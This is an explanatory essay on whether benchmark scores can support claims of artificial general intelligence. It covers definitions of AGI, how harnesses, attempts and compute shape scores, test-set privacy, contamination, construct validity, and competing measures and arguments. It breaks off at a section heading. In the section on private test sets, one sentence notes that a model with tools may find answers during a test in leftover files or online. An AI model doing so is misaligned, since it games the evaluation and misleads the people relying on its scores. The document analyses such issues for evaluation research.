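# Benchmark Scores as Evidence of Artificial General Intelligence, and the Effect of Training on the Test

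## What an AGI claim and a benchmark score are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI with roughly human breadth of ability. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. AI companies and commentators often cite benchmark scores as signs that AGI is close or already here. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the test, reported the same score in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It also reported a score of 62.7% for the same model with different software around it and a different reasoning-effort setting.

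Neither number is wrong, but anyone who uses them to argue for AGI has to define AGI and then explain how each number was produced.

### Three definitions of AGI

People who announce AGI often don't define it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing for Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, 2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, then said that AGI had arrived. According to *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), by the AGI Society, a researchers' association, neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold, and no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists.

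OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". Evidence that a system meets this definition would require a list of paid work, a rule for whether "most" means most jobs, hours or wages, and a comparison between what the system produces without human guidance and what people who do the work for a living produce. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the Google DeepMind paper that introduced the "Levels of AGI", credits the definition with offering a yardstick and not depending on how the machine works inside. It objects that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price, and that a system creates economic value only once it is deployed, which law or custom may prevent even when the system is technically able to do the work.

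The definition was also hard to put in a contract. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) followed a clause under which Microsoft would lose rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. The contractual test changed even though the Charter's wording stayed the same from 2019 on. A 2023 agreement reportedly set the bar at systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit, which measures ability only indirectly. The October 2025 version required an expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI, and by April 2026 the clause appeared to be no longer in effect. OpenAI has a benchmark closer to its own definition, GDPval, which draws its tasks from paid occupations. However, in a report on Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, EconoTimes (2026) noted that OpenAI reported no GDPval result for the model.

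The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI by learning, whereas OpenAI defines it by work. A system is AGI if it can "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Existing skills, however many, are not enough to show this. The evidence has to come from tasks that are unfamiliar to the system, with a record of how much practice the system and a person each needed. ARC-AGI-3 records this by counting the actions a player takes in each game. However, no finite set of games can sample every skill people can learn, so ARC Prize treats its tests as measures of the remaining gap between AI and AGI. A low score is evidence that the gap is still open, but a perfect score means only that the test can no longer detect it.

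Google DeepMind's framework defines levels of AGI rather than a single threshold. Morris and colleagues grade a system separately on performance, which is how well it does a task compared with people, and generality, which is how wide a range of tasks it does that well. Musser illustrates the difference in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* with pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. A general system reaches a level when it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks.

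| Level | Performance | What Morris and colleagues place there |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Level with an unskilled person, or slightly better | The 2023 claim by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig that language models already were AGI |
| 2. Competent | Median skilled adult or better | Many earlier definitions of AGI |
| 3. Expert | Top 10% of skilled adults | No definition named |
| 4. Exceptional | Top 1% of skilled adults | OpenAI's definition |
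| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | Artificial superintelligence |

Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks that "most" refers to either. They proposed no benchmark and left open what share of the tasks a system must pass, though they guessed that it would be very high but below 100%. They wrote that a tester can show that a system falls short of a level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot, whereas showing that it has reached the level requires it to pass most of a broad, growing benchmark, including tasks that testers add later. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that no institution has a fixed procedure for revising the levels or the choice of benchmarks, which leaves revision to somebody's discretion.

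*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind paper, supplies part of the missing test. It divides general intelligence into ten faculties, including memory, learning, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) and social cognition. It judges existing benchmarks insufficient and calls for unpublished tasks for each faculty, an outside auditor, and a profile of strengths and weaknesses instead of a single number. The 2023 levels compare a system with adults who have the skill in question, whereas the 2026 protocol compares it with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Most adults cannot program, so the same answers on a coding test would earn a far higher percentile under the newer protocol.

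A system might satisfy OpenAI's definition but not ARC Prize's if it did most office jobs better than people because it had trained on millions of examples of each job.

### How a benchmark run produces a score

A benchmark run is a mechanical procedure with many settings. The tester picks the items, which are individual questions or tasks. Software called the harness gives the model each item, relays the model's answers or moves, and controls what the model can remember and which tools it can use. A scoring rule then marks each result, for instance by matching it to a stored answer or running tests on code the model wrote. The published score is usually an average over items.

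Testers increasingly score the model and its harness together, because developers sell them together and outsiders often cannot separate them. Burnell and colleagues accept this practice but admit that it is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when they pick up a calculator.

A score can depend heavily on the number of attempts allowed. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out the logic of a program without its source code. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 88.0% with one attempt per task and 99.2% within four, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.9% and 68.7%. If all tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, a model with success rate *p* would succeed at least once in *k* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. GPT-5.6 Sol would then have scored about 96% within four attempts, far above its actual 68.7%, so it mostly failed the same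 tasks repeatedly. The one-attempt score measures how often a single try works, while the four-attempt score measures how many of the tasks the model can solve in at least one of four tries.

Compute, the amount of calculation the model may use, matters in a similar way. Current models have settings for how much they reason before answering, and OpenAI's launch tables list the best score at any setting. That is a reasonable measure of what a model can reach, though the best of several noisy runs tends to be slightly higher than the score from a new run. ARC Prize uses a single run. Its written policy also caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but it apparently did not apply this limit to Astra, whose listed runs cost between about $17,000 and $50,000.

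A score also depends partly on which items happen to be in the test. ARC Prize (2025) put 120 tasks in each evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3. At a score near 50%, the standard error for 120 tasks is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 120), or about 4.6 percentage points, so the usual 95% margin is roughly nine points either way. This calculation assumes that the tasks are a random sample from a larger pool, as does anyone who generalizes from the score to other tasks.

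A score needs a human baseline for comparison, and that baseline depends on who took the test and how the results are counted. At least two people solved each ARC-AGI-2 evaluation task within two attempts, yet average human performance on the public evaluation tasks was 66%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2*. A model that scored 80% would beat the average participant but still fail tasks that some participants solved, so it could defensibly be described as either above or below human level. Burnell and colleagues ask that people and systems get the same instructions, answer format and tools.

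*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) treats a score as a joint property of the system, the harness, the effort put into drawing out good answers, the sample of items, and the overlap with training data. Readers seldom get all of this information. Leaderboards publish the system and the score, and only 13% of the documents in the paper's audit reported the effort. That figure is rough because the two outside coders often disagreed about when an entry applied.

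### Public, semi-private and private test sets

Language models learn from text from much of the internet, so a benchmark that anyone can download may well end up in their training data. The usual name for this is contamination, which covers benchmark items, their answers and close copies of them. Testers guard against it by keeping some items private.

When test items are public, outsiders can inspect them, rerun the test and find the tester's mistakes, such as faulty answers. But publishing the items gives no protection against a model that has seen them before.

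Semi-private items are unpublished, which keeps them out of ordinary web scrapes. But many leading models run only on their developers' servers, so testers have to send the items there. ARC Prize requires developers to agree to retain no data, though it concedes that limited leakage can still build up over time. It also keeps web search off, since a search query could leak an item, and releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. It monitors the gap between scores on public and semi-private items as well, because a narrowing gap can mean that the semi-private items are leaking.

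Private items never leave machines the tester controls or trusts, so they are protected from the model's developer as well. But they can only test systems that the tester can run on those machines. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams took part in a 2025 contest that used ARC-AGI-2's private set. That set cannot be used to test a model like Astra, which OpenAI does not release for download. The strictest kind of test set is therefore unavailable for most of the models that people call AGI.

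Angulo and colleagues argue that keeping a test set private blocks only one of the routes by which answers can reach a model. A secret medical benchmark written from published case reports is compromised from the start, because the reports are on the web. A secret forecasting question does not test forecasting if the event happened before the model's training ended. A model with tools may also find the answers during the test, in leftover files or online, even if they were not in its training data.

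### Four kinds of overlap with training data

Suppose a test includes this question: "A train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 11:05. How many minutes does the journey last?" The answer is 85. Four things could have happened before the test.

- Exact item with its answer: the benchmark file sits in a public code repository, and a web crawl picks up the question together with "85".
- Paraphrase or translation: a Spanish worksheet has the same train and the same times. A filter that looks for matching strings of English words will miss it.
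- Discussion elsewhere on the web: a blogger complains that models answer 165 on the train question, because they subtract the times as if they were decimals, and mentions that the right answer is 85. The question itself need not appear in the post.
- Training on similar tasks: a developer generates 100,000 timetable problems with other trains and other times, and trains the model on them. The scored item is not among them.

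Researchers broadly agree that copies and rewordings of a test item are contamination. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) cites work that counts even synonym substitution as contamination. Discussion of an item is harder to trace, and *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) warns that solution fragments and discussion records can remain after a developer deletes every exact question. *Benchmark Data Contamination of Large Language Models* (2024) also counts indirect information, such as how often each answer option is correct.

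People disagree about whether developers should train a model on tasks similar to those in a benchmark. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) lists training on benchmark-like questions and answers as one of the mechanisms of contamination. ARC Prize publishes training tasks for ARC-AGI-2 and explicitly allows developers to train on them. Common sense supports ARC Prize's position. A model that practises on some timetables and then solves others has learned something about timetables, just as students can practise on past papers without cheating if the exam questions are new.

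The objection is that practice can change what the test measures. Angulo and colleagues propose asking whether keeping the test secret would have prevented the exposure. Secrecy would have prevented exposure to copies, translations and discussion of an item, but not to 100,000 home-made timetable problems. Because nothing leaked in the timetable case, they regard it as a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. They point to models that score well on newly written word problems but fail when someone changes the names or numbers or adds an irrelevant clause. They set no general threshold, but say the tester should choose a set of harmless changes in advance and report scores on both the original and the altered items.

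How much the objection matters depends on the definition of AGI. Under OpenAI's definition, if a system practises on a million invoices and then processes them better than an accountant, that skill counts toward AGI because it is useful for paid work. ARC Prize defines AGI by how efficiently a system learns something new, so heavy practice on similar tasks prevents the test from measuring that.

### From a score to a claim of AGI

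An argument that begins with "the model scored X" and ends with "this is AGI" passes through at least these steps:

1. The model achieved the score under known conditions: harness, attempts, reasoning effort and cost.
2. It did so without prior access to the answers and without finding them during the run.
3. It would do about as well on fresh items of the same kind, including altered versions of familiar ones.
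4. Success on such items takes the ability that the benchmark is supposed to measure.
5. That ability, together with others that the same system has shown, covers the breadth in the chosen definition of AGI.
6. Across that breadth the system reaches the level the definition sets, against a stated group of people under comparable conditions.
7. The performance carries over to real tasks, which are often longer and messier than test items and come without a scoring rule.

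If any step fails, the claim is unsupported but not necessarily false, because a very capable system can have a contaminated score. The words "the same system" in step 5 rule out combining results from different systems. Within days of the AGI statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed proof on a famous open problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. As the AGI Society points out, an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. Producing the proof therefore cannot be counted alongside Astra's benchmark scores as though one system had done both.

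## When a score supports a claim of general intelligence

Even if Astra never saw the test items, the harness was fair, and a second run would give the same scores, those scores support a claim of general intelligence only if there is reason to think the benchmark measures it. A child who wins a spelling contest can spell and probably has a good memory, but her win is poor evidence that she can plan a journey. Psychologists have worked on this problem since the 1950s, because nobody can observe intelligence directly and testers have to use tasks that stand in for it.

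### Construct validity

Several kinds of evidence can support a benchmark's construct validity. The tasks should cover all the important parts of the ability (content validity). Scores should predict performance outside the test (predictive and ecological validity). They should also correlate more strongly with scores on other tests of the same ability than with scores on tests of different abilities (convergent and discriminant validity). Content validity is especially hard to establish for AGI, because general intelligence is supposed to cover most of what people can do with their minds.

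In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how often the makers of language-model benchmarks supply such evidence. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They narrowed these to 2,189 with a keyword search, then to 522 with a language model. 29 expert reviewers read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, answering the same set of questions about each paper.

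Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers classed nearly half of those definitions as contested. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid, 32.4% compared models with people, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate because, when a second reviewer went through 46 of the papers, the two reviewers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review covers only conference papers, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies publish themselves.

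Bean and colleagues examine in detail GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems that its makers offered as a test of informal reasoning. The reviewers judge it a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school maths questions. They are less comfortable with treating it as a measure of general logical reasoning, partly because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, and the score does not separate these skills. They also think contamination has probably raised GSM8K scores over the years, since models did markedly worse on a new set of similar questions.

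A benchmark can cover less than its name suggests, even when every item is sound. Some benchmarks reuse questions from the AIME, an American maths exam that students take without calculators. The questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score is weak evidence of ability on problems with awkward numbers. Bean and colleagues also point out that when many researchers spend years trying to improve on the same benchmark, they keep the techniques that happen to suit it, so scores rise faster than the underlying ability even if nobody trains on the items.

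### The case against "general" benchmarks

The broader objection predates the current AGI claims. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its DeBERTa model had beaten the human baseline on SuperGLUE, a set of English-language tasks, and called this a milestone toward general AI. Later that year Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no dataset could support such a claim. Their title comes from a Sesame Street book about a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. Its rooms are arbitrary (one holds only carrots), and a last door marked "Everything Else" leads back outside.

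Raji and colleagues examined two benchmarks that researchers treated as general. The makers of GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, collected about 30 proposals in an informal survey of colleagues and filtered them mainly by practical matters such as licensing, file format and whether existing models already did too well. They kept two tasks on single sentences, two on similarity and paraphrase, and four on inference. ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, took its categories from an English dictionary database, and 45% of its images in 2011 came from the United States, against about 1% each from China and India. Raji and colleagues concluded that both benchmarks sampled what was convenient to collect. They argued that adding more tasks would not help, because a finite dataset cannot stand for an ability without limits. They would reserve benchmarks for well-defined practical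 tasks and study broader abilities by other means, such as error analysis and tests designed to make a system fail.

A finite test can support a broad conclusion if performance on the tested tasks correlates with performance on the untested ones. A driving test covers only a few streets, but it is decent evidence about others because people who can handle those few can usually handle the rest. The finiteness of a benchmark therefore doesn't rule out a claim of general intelligence. The objection that its tasks are chosen arbitrarily is harder to answer. Raji and colleagues say that a serious test of general ability would choose its tasks systematically or from a theory of cognition. François Chollet and Dan Hendrycks have both tried to do this, starting from very different theories.

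### Chollet's measure: how efficiently a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the paper that introduced the first ARC test, Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. He argued that skill at a task is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can produce it with training data or build it in by hand. A chess program that beats every human, for example, may be unable to learn draughts.

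He put this into a formula. Leaving out the averaging over different courses of training, it has roughly this form:

*I* ≈ average over tasks of [ *w* × *GD* ÷ (*P* + *E*) ]

Here *w* is the value placed on reaching a required level of skill at the task. *P* is the relevant knowledge the system started with (its priors), and *E* is the relevant information it received in training (its experience). *GD* is generalization difficulty, which measures how far the task goes beyond the training. In an invented example, two systems reach the same skill on the same task, with *w* = 1 and *GD* = 0.5. If the first needed a total of 10 units of priors and experience and the second needed 1,000, the task adds 0.05 to the first system's average and 0.0005 to the second's. Systems with identical test scores can therefore differ a hundredfold in measured intelligence.

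Generalization difficulty has its own definition, which uses the length of computer programs:

*GD* = *H*(test solution | training solution) ÷ *H*(test solution)

*H*(test solution) is the length of the shortest program that produces a solution to the test task. The numerator is the length of the shortest program that does so with the best solution to the training tasks as input. *GD* is near 0 if the training solution already solves the test, because almost nothing remains to be written, and near 1 if the training solution doesn't help. Heavy practice on similar tasks therefore lowers the result both by raising *E* and by lowering *GD*.

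In the column *On a measure of intelligence*, Gurevich (2024) shows that *GD* depends on the choice of programming language. Suppose the two program lengths are 1 and 100, so that *GD* is 0.01. In another language where every program is a million units longer, the ratio becomes 1,000,001 to 1,000,100, or almost exactly 1, so a task that was very close to the training now appears to be about as far from it as possible. One could fix a single language with little built-in knowledge, but *H* would still be uncomputable, meaning that no algorithm can find it for every string or even always come within a fixed distance of it. Gurevich doesn't think this matters much to Chollet's approach, because the formula serves as inspiration and nobody needs to evaluate it. In practice, testers use substitutes, such as the number of actions a player takes in an ARC-AGI-3 game. With a commercial model, they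 can observe the actions during the test but usually not the practice beforehand, which *P* and *E* are meant to capture.

Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, questioned the definition itself. He told Gurevich that Chollet has a model but has not shown which real phenomenon it corresponds to. Some of what people mean by intelligence, such as whatever IQ tests measure, is hard to reduce to learning speed. By contrast, Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI before companies took up the term, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the whole internet. He said it would be more compact than a person and would have read less, but would still learn and reason better.

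### A battery of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make that testable, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed from a century of statistical work on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate, and which shaped most modern IQ tests. The paper derives ten domains from the theory, each worth 10% of the total score. A system that passes everything scores 100%, which counts as AGI.

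| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | From decoding words to composing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Novel problems, planning, reading other minds | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
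| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from experience | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling fluently and without inventing | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, generating and reasoning about images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

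Both models are now old, so 57% is not a measure of what AI can do at the end of 2026. The pattern of scores is more informative than the total. GPT-5 got full marks in reading, writing and mathematics but zero for storing new memories, a combination that would be very strange in a healthy adult.

The design avoids some of the faults that Raji and colleagues found in GLUE. The domains come from a theory that predates language models, and the battery specifies abilities to test, not a fixed list of questions that a developer could put into training data. Anyone can write new tasks and grade them by hand, though this means two assessors might reach different scores for the same model. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* separates the theory, which nobody designed to reach a verdict on AI, from later choices about how to adapt the tests, weight them and certify a pass. It says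 assessors should disclose those choices.

Equal weighting is one of those choices. It treats a percentage point in any domain as equal to a point in any other. Moving the weight of memory storage to mathematics would have raised GPT-5's score from 57% to 67% with the same answers. The weights make no difference at 100%, which requires full marks in every domain. They affect only statements about how close a system is, but those are the statements people quote. A system with full marks in nine domains and none in memory storage would score 90% but forget whatever it learned on the job.

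*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) starts from this weakness. In people, a severe deficit in one ability usually impairs overall performance, so the paper recalculates AGI scores under a range of averaging rules that penalise unevenness to different degrees. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten domain scores and takes the tenth root, is a familiar example. GPT-5's geometric mean would be 0%, because one of its domain scores is zero. That seems as misleading as 57%, given how much the model could do, and suggests that the profile should not be reduced to one number.

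The choice of abilities is also open to question. The version of the theory that Hendrycks and colleagues used has sixteen broad abilities, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), and they left out six physical or sensory ones, such as touch and bodily coordination, because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs. They also exclude the kind of specialised knowledge people are paid for at work, so a high score would not satisfy OpenAI's definition of AGI.

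Human tests have a further weakness when a machine takes them. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) points out that developers can take an IQ test apart and train a system separately on each kind of question. People can practise for IQ tests too, but they can't easily become superb at every subtest while staying helpless at everything else. Engineers, by contrast, have already built programs solely to solve IQ-test problems. The paper adds that a system trained on material related to the test may outscore one that wasn't, even if the second is better at everything else. Hendrycks and colleagues specify narrow abilities and rely on testers to write varied tasks for each one. This makes it harder to train for the exact questions, but it also gives developers a list of abilities to train for.

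### Scores that rise together

There is statistical support for reading benchmark scores as evidence of generality, though the case has looked weak so far. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even on quite different subjects. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* compared how models rank on 17 benchmarks. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. If coding and mathematics were separate skills that developers had to develop one at a time, one would expect a much larger drop.

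The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which led him to propose a general factor of human intelligence, known as *g*, in 1904. Researchers have since applied factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces many correlated scores with a few underlying quantities, to language models' scores. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found that one general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, compared with 40 to 50% in human samples. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found 90% across 19 models and five benchmarks.

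Epoch AI uses the same regularity to build its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale, and by July 2026 the group had added seven more, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The method relies on models that have taken more than one of the tests. If models A and B took one test, and models B and C took a harder one, Epoch AI can use B's two results to estimate how much harder the second test is, and then compare A with C. Models earn a higher index by doing well on harder benchmarks, so the scale can extend past the point where individual benchmarks saturate.

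Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google gave Musser a reason to expect such a factor. Predicting the next word of any text requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, so training on this one task develops many abilities. If he is right, the driving-test reasoning applies, and success on a finite set of tasks is evidence about untested tasks because both depend on one broad ability.

The number of factors is less settled. In 2023 Burnell and others found three (comprehension, reasoning and language modelling) in the scores of 29 models, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found that a single factor fitted leaderboard data well, though it didn't fully explain the correlations between some benchmarks, such as two that both involve mathematics. Epoch AI's *Benchmark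 Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reported one large component and a borderline second one, named after Anthropic's Claude models because they scored high on it. Models that scored high on the second component were good at agentic tasks (work that takes many steps with tools) but worse at vision and mathematics. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreements to changes in which models researchers test and to sets of benchmarks that cover too little.

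Part of the correlation comes from time. As Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* acknowledges, models released years apart differ on almost any task. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, newer models have more compute, more data and better training, which could improve unrelated skills together. The general factor would then be real, but it would partly measure how much effort went into a model. Developers would also strengthen it by training on tasks similar to many benchmarks at once.

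The choice of benchmarks matters too. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* does not call its factor artificial general intelligence, because its tests were too alike and true AGI should also appear on spatial tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats the 75% figure both as strong evidence of general capability and as a sign that current benchmarks keep measuring the same thing. Even within a narrow set, some tests barely correlate. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge.

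The most serious limit is that factor analysis uses only differences between models. If every model lacks an ability, that ability contributes nothing to the correlations, and the common factor can look perfectly general without it. GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, both scored zero on storing new memories. A common factor is good evidence that a model that beats its rivals on ten benchmarks will beat them on an eleventh of the same sort, but it cannot show how far any of them are from the breadth of human ability. Epoch AI's index also has no natural human level. Epoch AI set the units by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its field.

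### The argument that behaviour already suffices

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, four academics in philosophy, linguistics and computer science, made the strongest published case that AGI is already here. Their essay appeared in *Nature* in early 2026, months before Astra. They start from an informal definition of a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and argue that people apply this definition unfairly to machines.

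We judge whether a colleague understands algebra by talking to her and watching her solve problems, without examining her brain, and we give her the benefit of the doubt. No single test is conclusive, but evidence accumulates, and Chen and his co-authors think AI should be judged the same way. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three tiers of evidence. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation good enough to pass a Turing test; in a 2025 experiment, participants took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second is expert performance, such as gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and his co-authors placed the leading models of the time in the first two tiers, and we routinely call people generally intelligent on less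 evidence.

They then remove requirements they consider irrelevant. General intelligence need not be perfect, since people misremember and reason badly too. It need not include every skill, because no human has them all. It doesn't require a body, since the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They argue that it also doesn't require a system to set its own goals, because an oracle that only spoke when asked could still be intelligent. They also argue against Chollet's line of thought by pointing out that two chess masters can be equally good at chess even if one took ten years to reach that level and the other took one.

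The chess comparison does not settle the disagreement with Chollet, which is over whether skill should count as intelligence. It shows that a slow learner can become highly skilled, which Chollet never denied, and the essay makes a good case that acquired skill is worth having. But most people would guess that the second player learns faster in general, and would bet on him to do better at an unfamiliar game.

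Philosophers raised other objections in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Daniel Story wrote that the definition of AGI seems to shift. If AGI means doing almost all human cognitive tasks, and some of these involve controlling a body, then dismissing embodiment as a human bias conflicts with the definition, which is itself based on humans. Will Conner wrote that general intelligence plausibly requires forming new goals in response to new situations, and that the oracle comparison rests on the undefended assumption that it doesn't.

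Tim Maudlin considers a machine that looks up its replies in a table listing a suitable reply to every possible conversation. It would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin admits that such a table could not fit in the visible universe. He uses it to argue that we infer intelligence from behaviour because it is the best explanation of the behaviour, and that the best explanation depends on everything else we know. We know that a colleague has a human brain and isn't reading her answers off her phone. A shopper who knows that a nearby factory makes excellent plastic fruit can no longer tell at a glance whether an apple grew on a tree. For AI, the relevant background knowledge includes what the developer trained the model on.

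In their reply *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro say that as the money at stake has grown, developers have trained more often on benchmarks or on synthetic data that closely resembles them. Models then do well on the test, they say, but get worse when conditions change slightly. They cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs containing people and could do so with photographs they had never seen. Few people would say the pigeons had the concept of a person, so a system that succeeds on new items of the same kind may still lack the ability the test is meant to measure.

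Some of their other evidence is now out of date. They describe the open maths problems that AI had solved by then as sometimes obscure, and the solutions as mostly rapid recombination of known techniques. But the Navier–Stokes proof from September 2026 concerns a famous problem. They also write that models struggle with long chains of work. But in July 2026 Epoch AI described MirrorCode, a test in which AI systems program for weeks at a time without help to rebuild real software, and the best model scored 56%.

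Vannacci (2026) raises a more radical objection in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*. On this view, we call people intelligent because we have no other explanation for what they do, whereas engineers built language models and know that they work by predicting text. Since that mechanism already explains the models' behaviour, calling them intelligent adds nothing. This argument seems mistaken. Human thought presumably has a mechanism too, and a complete account of neurons would not show that people had never been intelligent. Bergen also disputes that anyone can yet explain the models' behaviour. He told Johnson that researchers built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

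The uneven abilities of AI systems are a bigger problem for Chen's argument. When a person wins an olympiad medal in mathematics, we can assume she can do primary-school sums, because people who can do the first can almost always do the second. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes models that beat people at advanced mathematics but sometimes fail at elementary problems, or that answer a question correctly in one wording and get it wrong in another. We can therefore infer less from the same medal about a model than about a person. Benchmark scores can still be highly correlated despite this unevenness, because each score is an average over many items and doesn't show which ones the model failed.

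### How much a pass should change the odds

Much of this dispute comes down to a single number: how likely a system without general intelligence would be to pass the same test. The following example uses invented figures. Suppose a system is either general or narrow, a general system would pass a certain benchmark with probability 0.9, and a narrow one would pass with probability 0.1. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that the system is general by the ratio of these probabilities:

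0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9

Now suppose the developer has trained the system on thousands of similar tasks. A general system still passes with probability 0.9, but the training raises a narrow system's chance to 0.5. The multiplier falls to:

0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8

Someone who initially thought there was a 20% chance that the system is general (odds of 1 to 4) would raise that to about 69% in the first case and 31% in the second. The leaderboard score is the same in both cases, and the training need not have included any test items.

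Training on the test weakens a failure as evidence less than it weakens a success. Without the training, a general system fails with probability 0.1 and a narrow one with probability 0.9, so a failure divides the odds that a system is general by 9. With the training, a narrow system fails half the time, and a failure still divides the odds by 5. ARC Prize and Google DeepMind describe the same asymmetry.

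Multiplying the odds again for each further benchmark requires the results to be independent once we know whether the system is general or narrow. If they are, two passes raise the odds 81-fold in the untrained case, and ten would convince practically anyone. But if a developer has prepared a narrow system for both benchmarks, a pass on one makes a pass on the other more likely, and the second pass raises the odds by less than a factor of 9. If every narrow system that passes the first benchmark also passes the second, as every general one does, the second pass doesn't change the odds at all.

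Chen and his co-authors could reply that their evidence is much broader than any benchmark. They know of no narrow system that can write a sonnet, prove a theorem and advise on a lease, so they would consider the chance of one doing all three tiny. Marcus and his co-authors think the chance is considerable when developers train for so many of the tests in advance. Neither side has measured it. A tester who wants a pass to be stronger evidence of general intelligence has to reduce that chance by setting tasks that the developer could not have prepared the system for.

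## OpenAI's o3 and the first two ARC-AGI tests

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI and ARC Prize announced that OpenAI's new model, o3, had scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles on which GPT-4o had scored 5%. Chollet had designed the puzzles in 2019 so that nobody could prepare for them, but OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the published examples. Nobody outside the company knows how much that helped.

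### How a grid puzzle works

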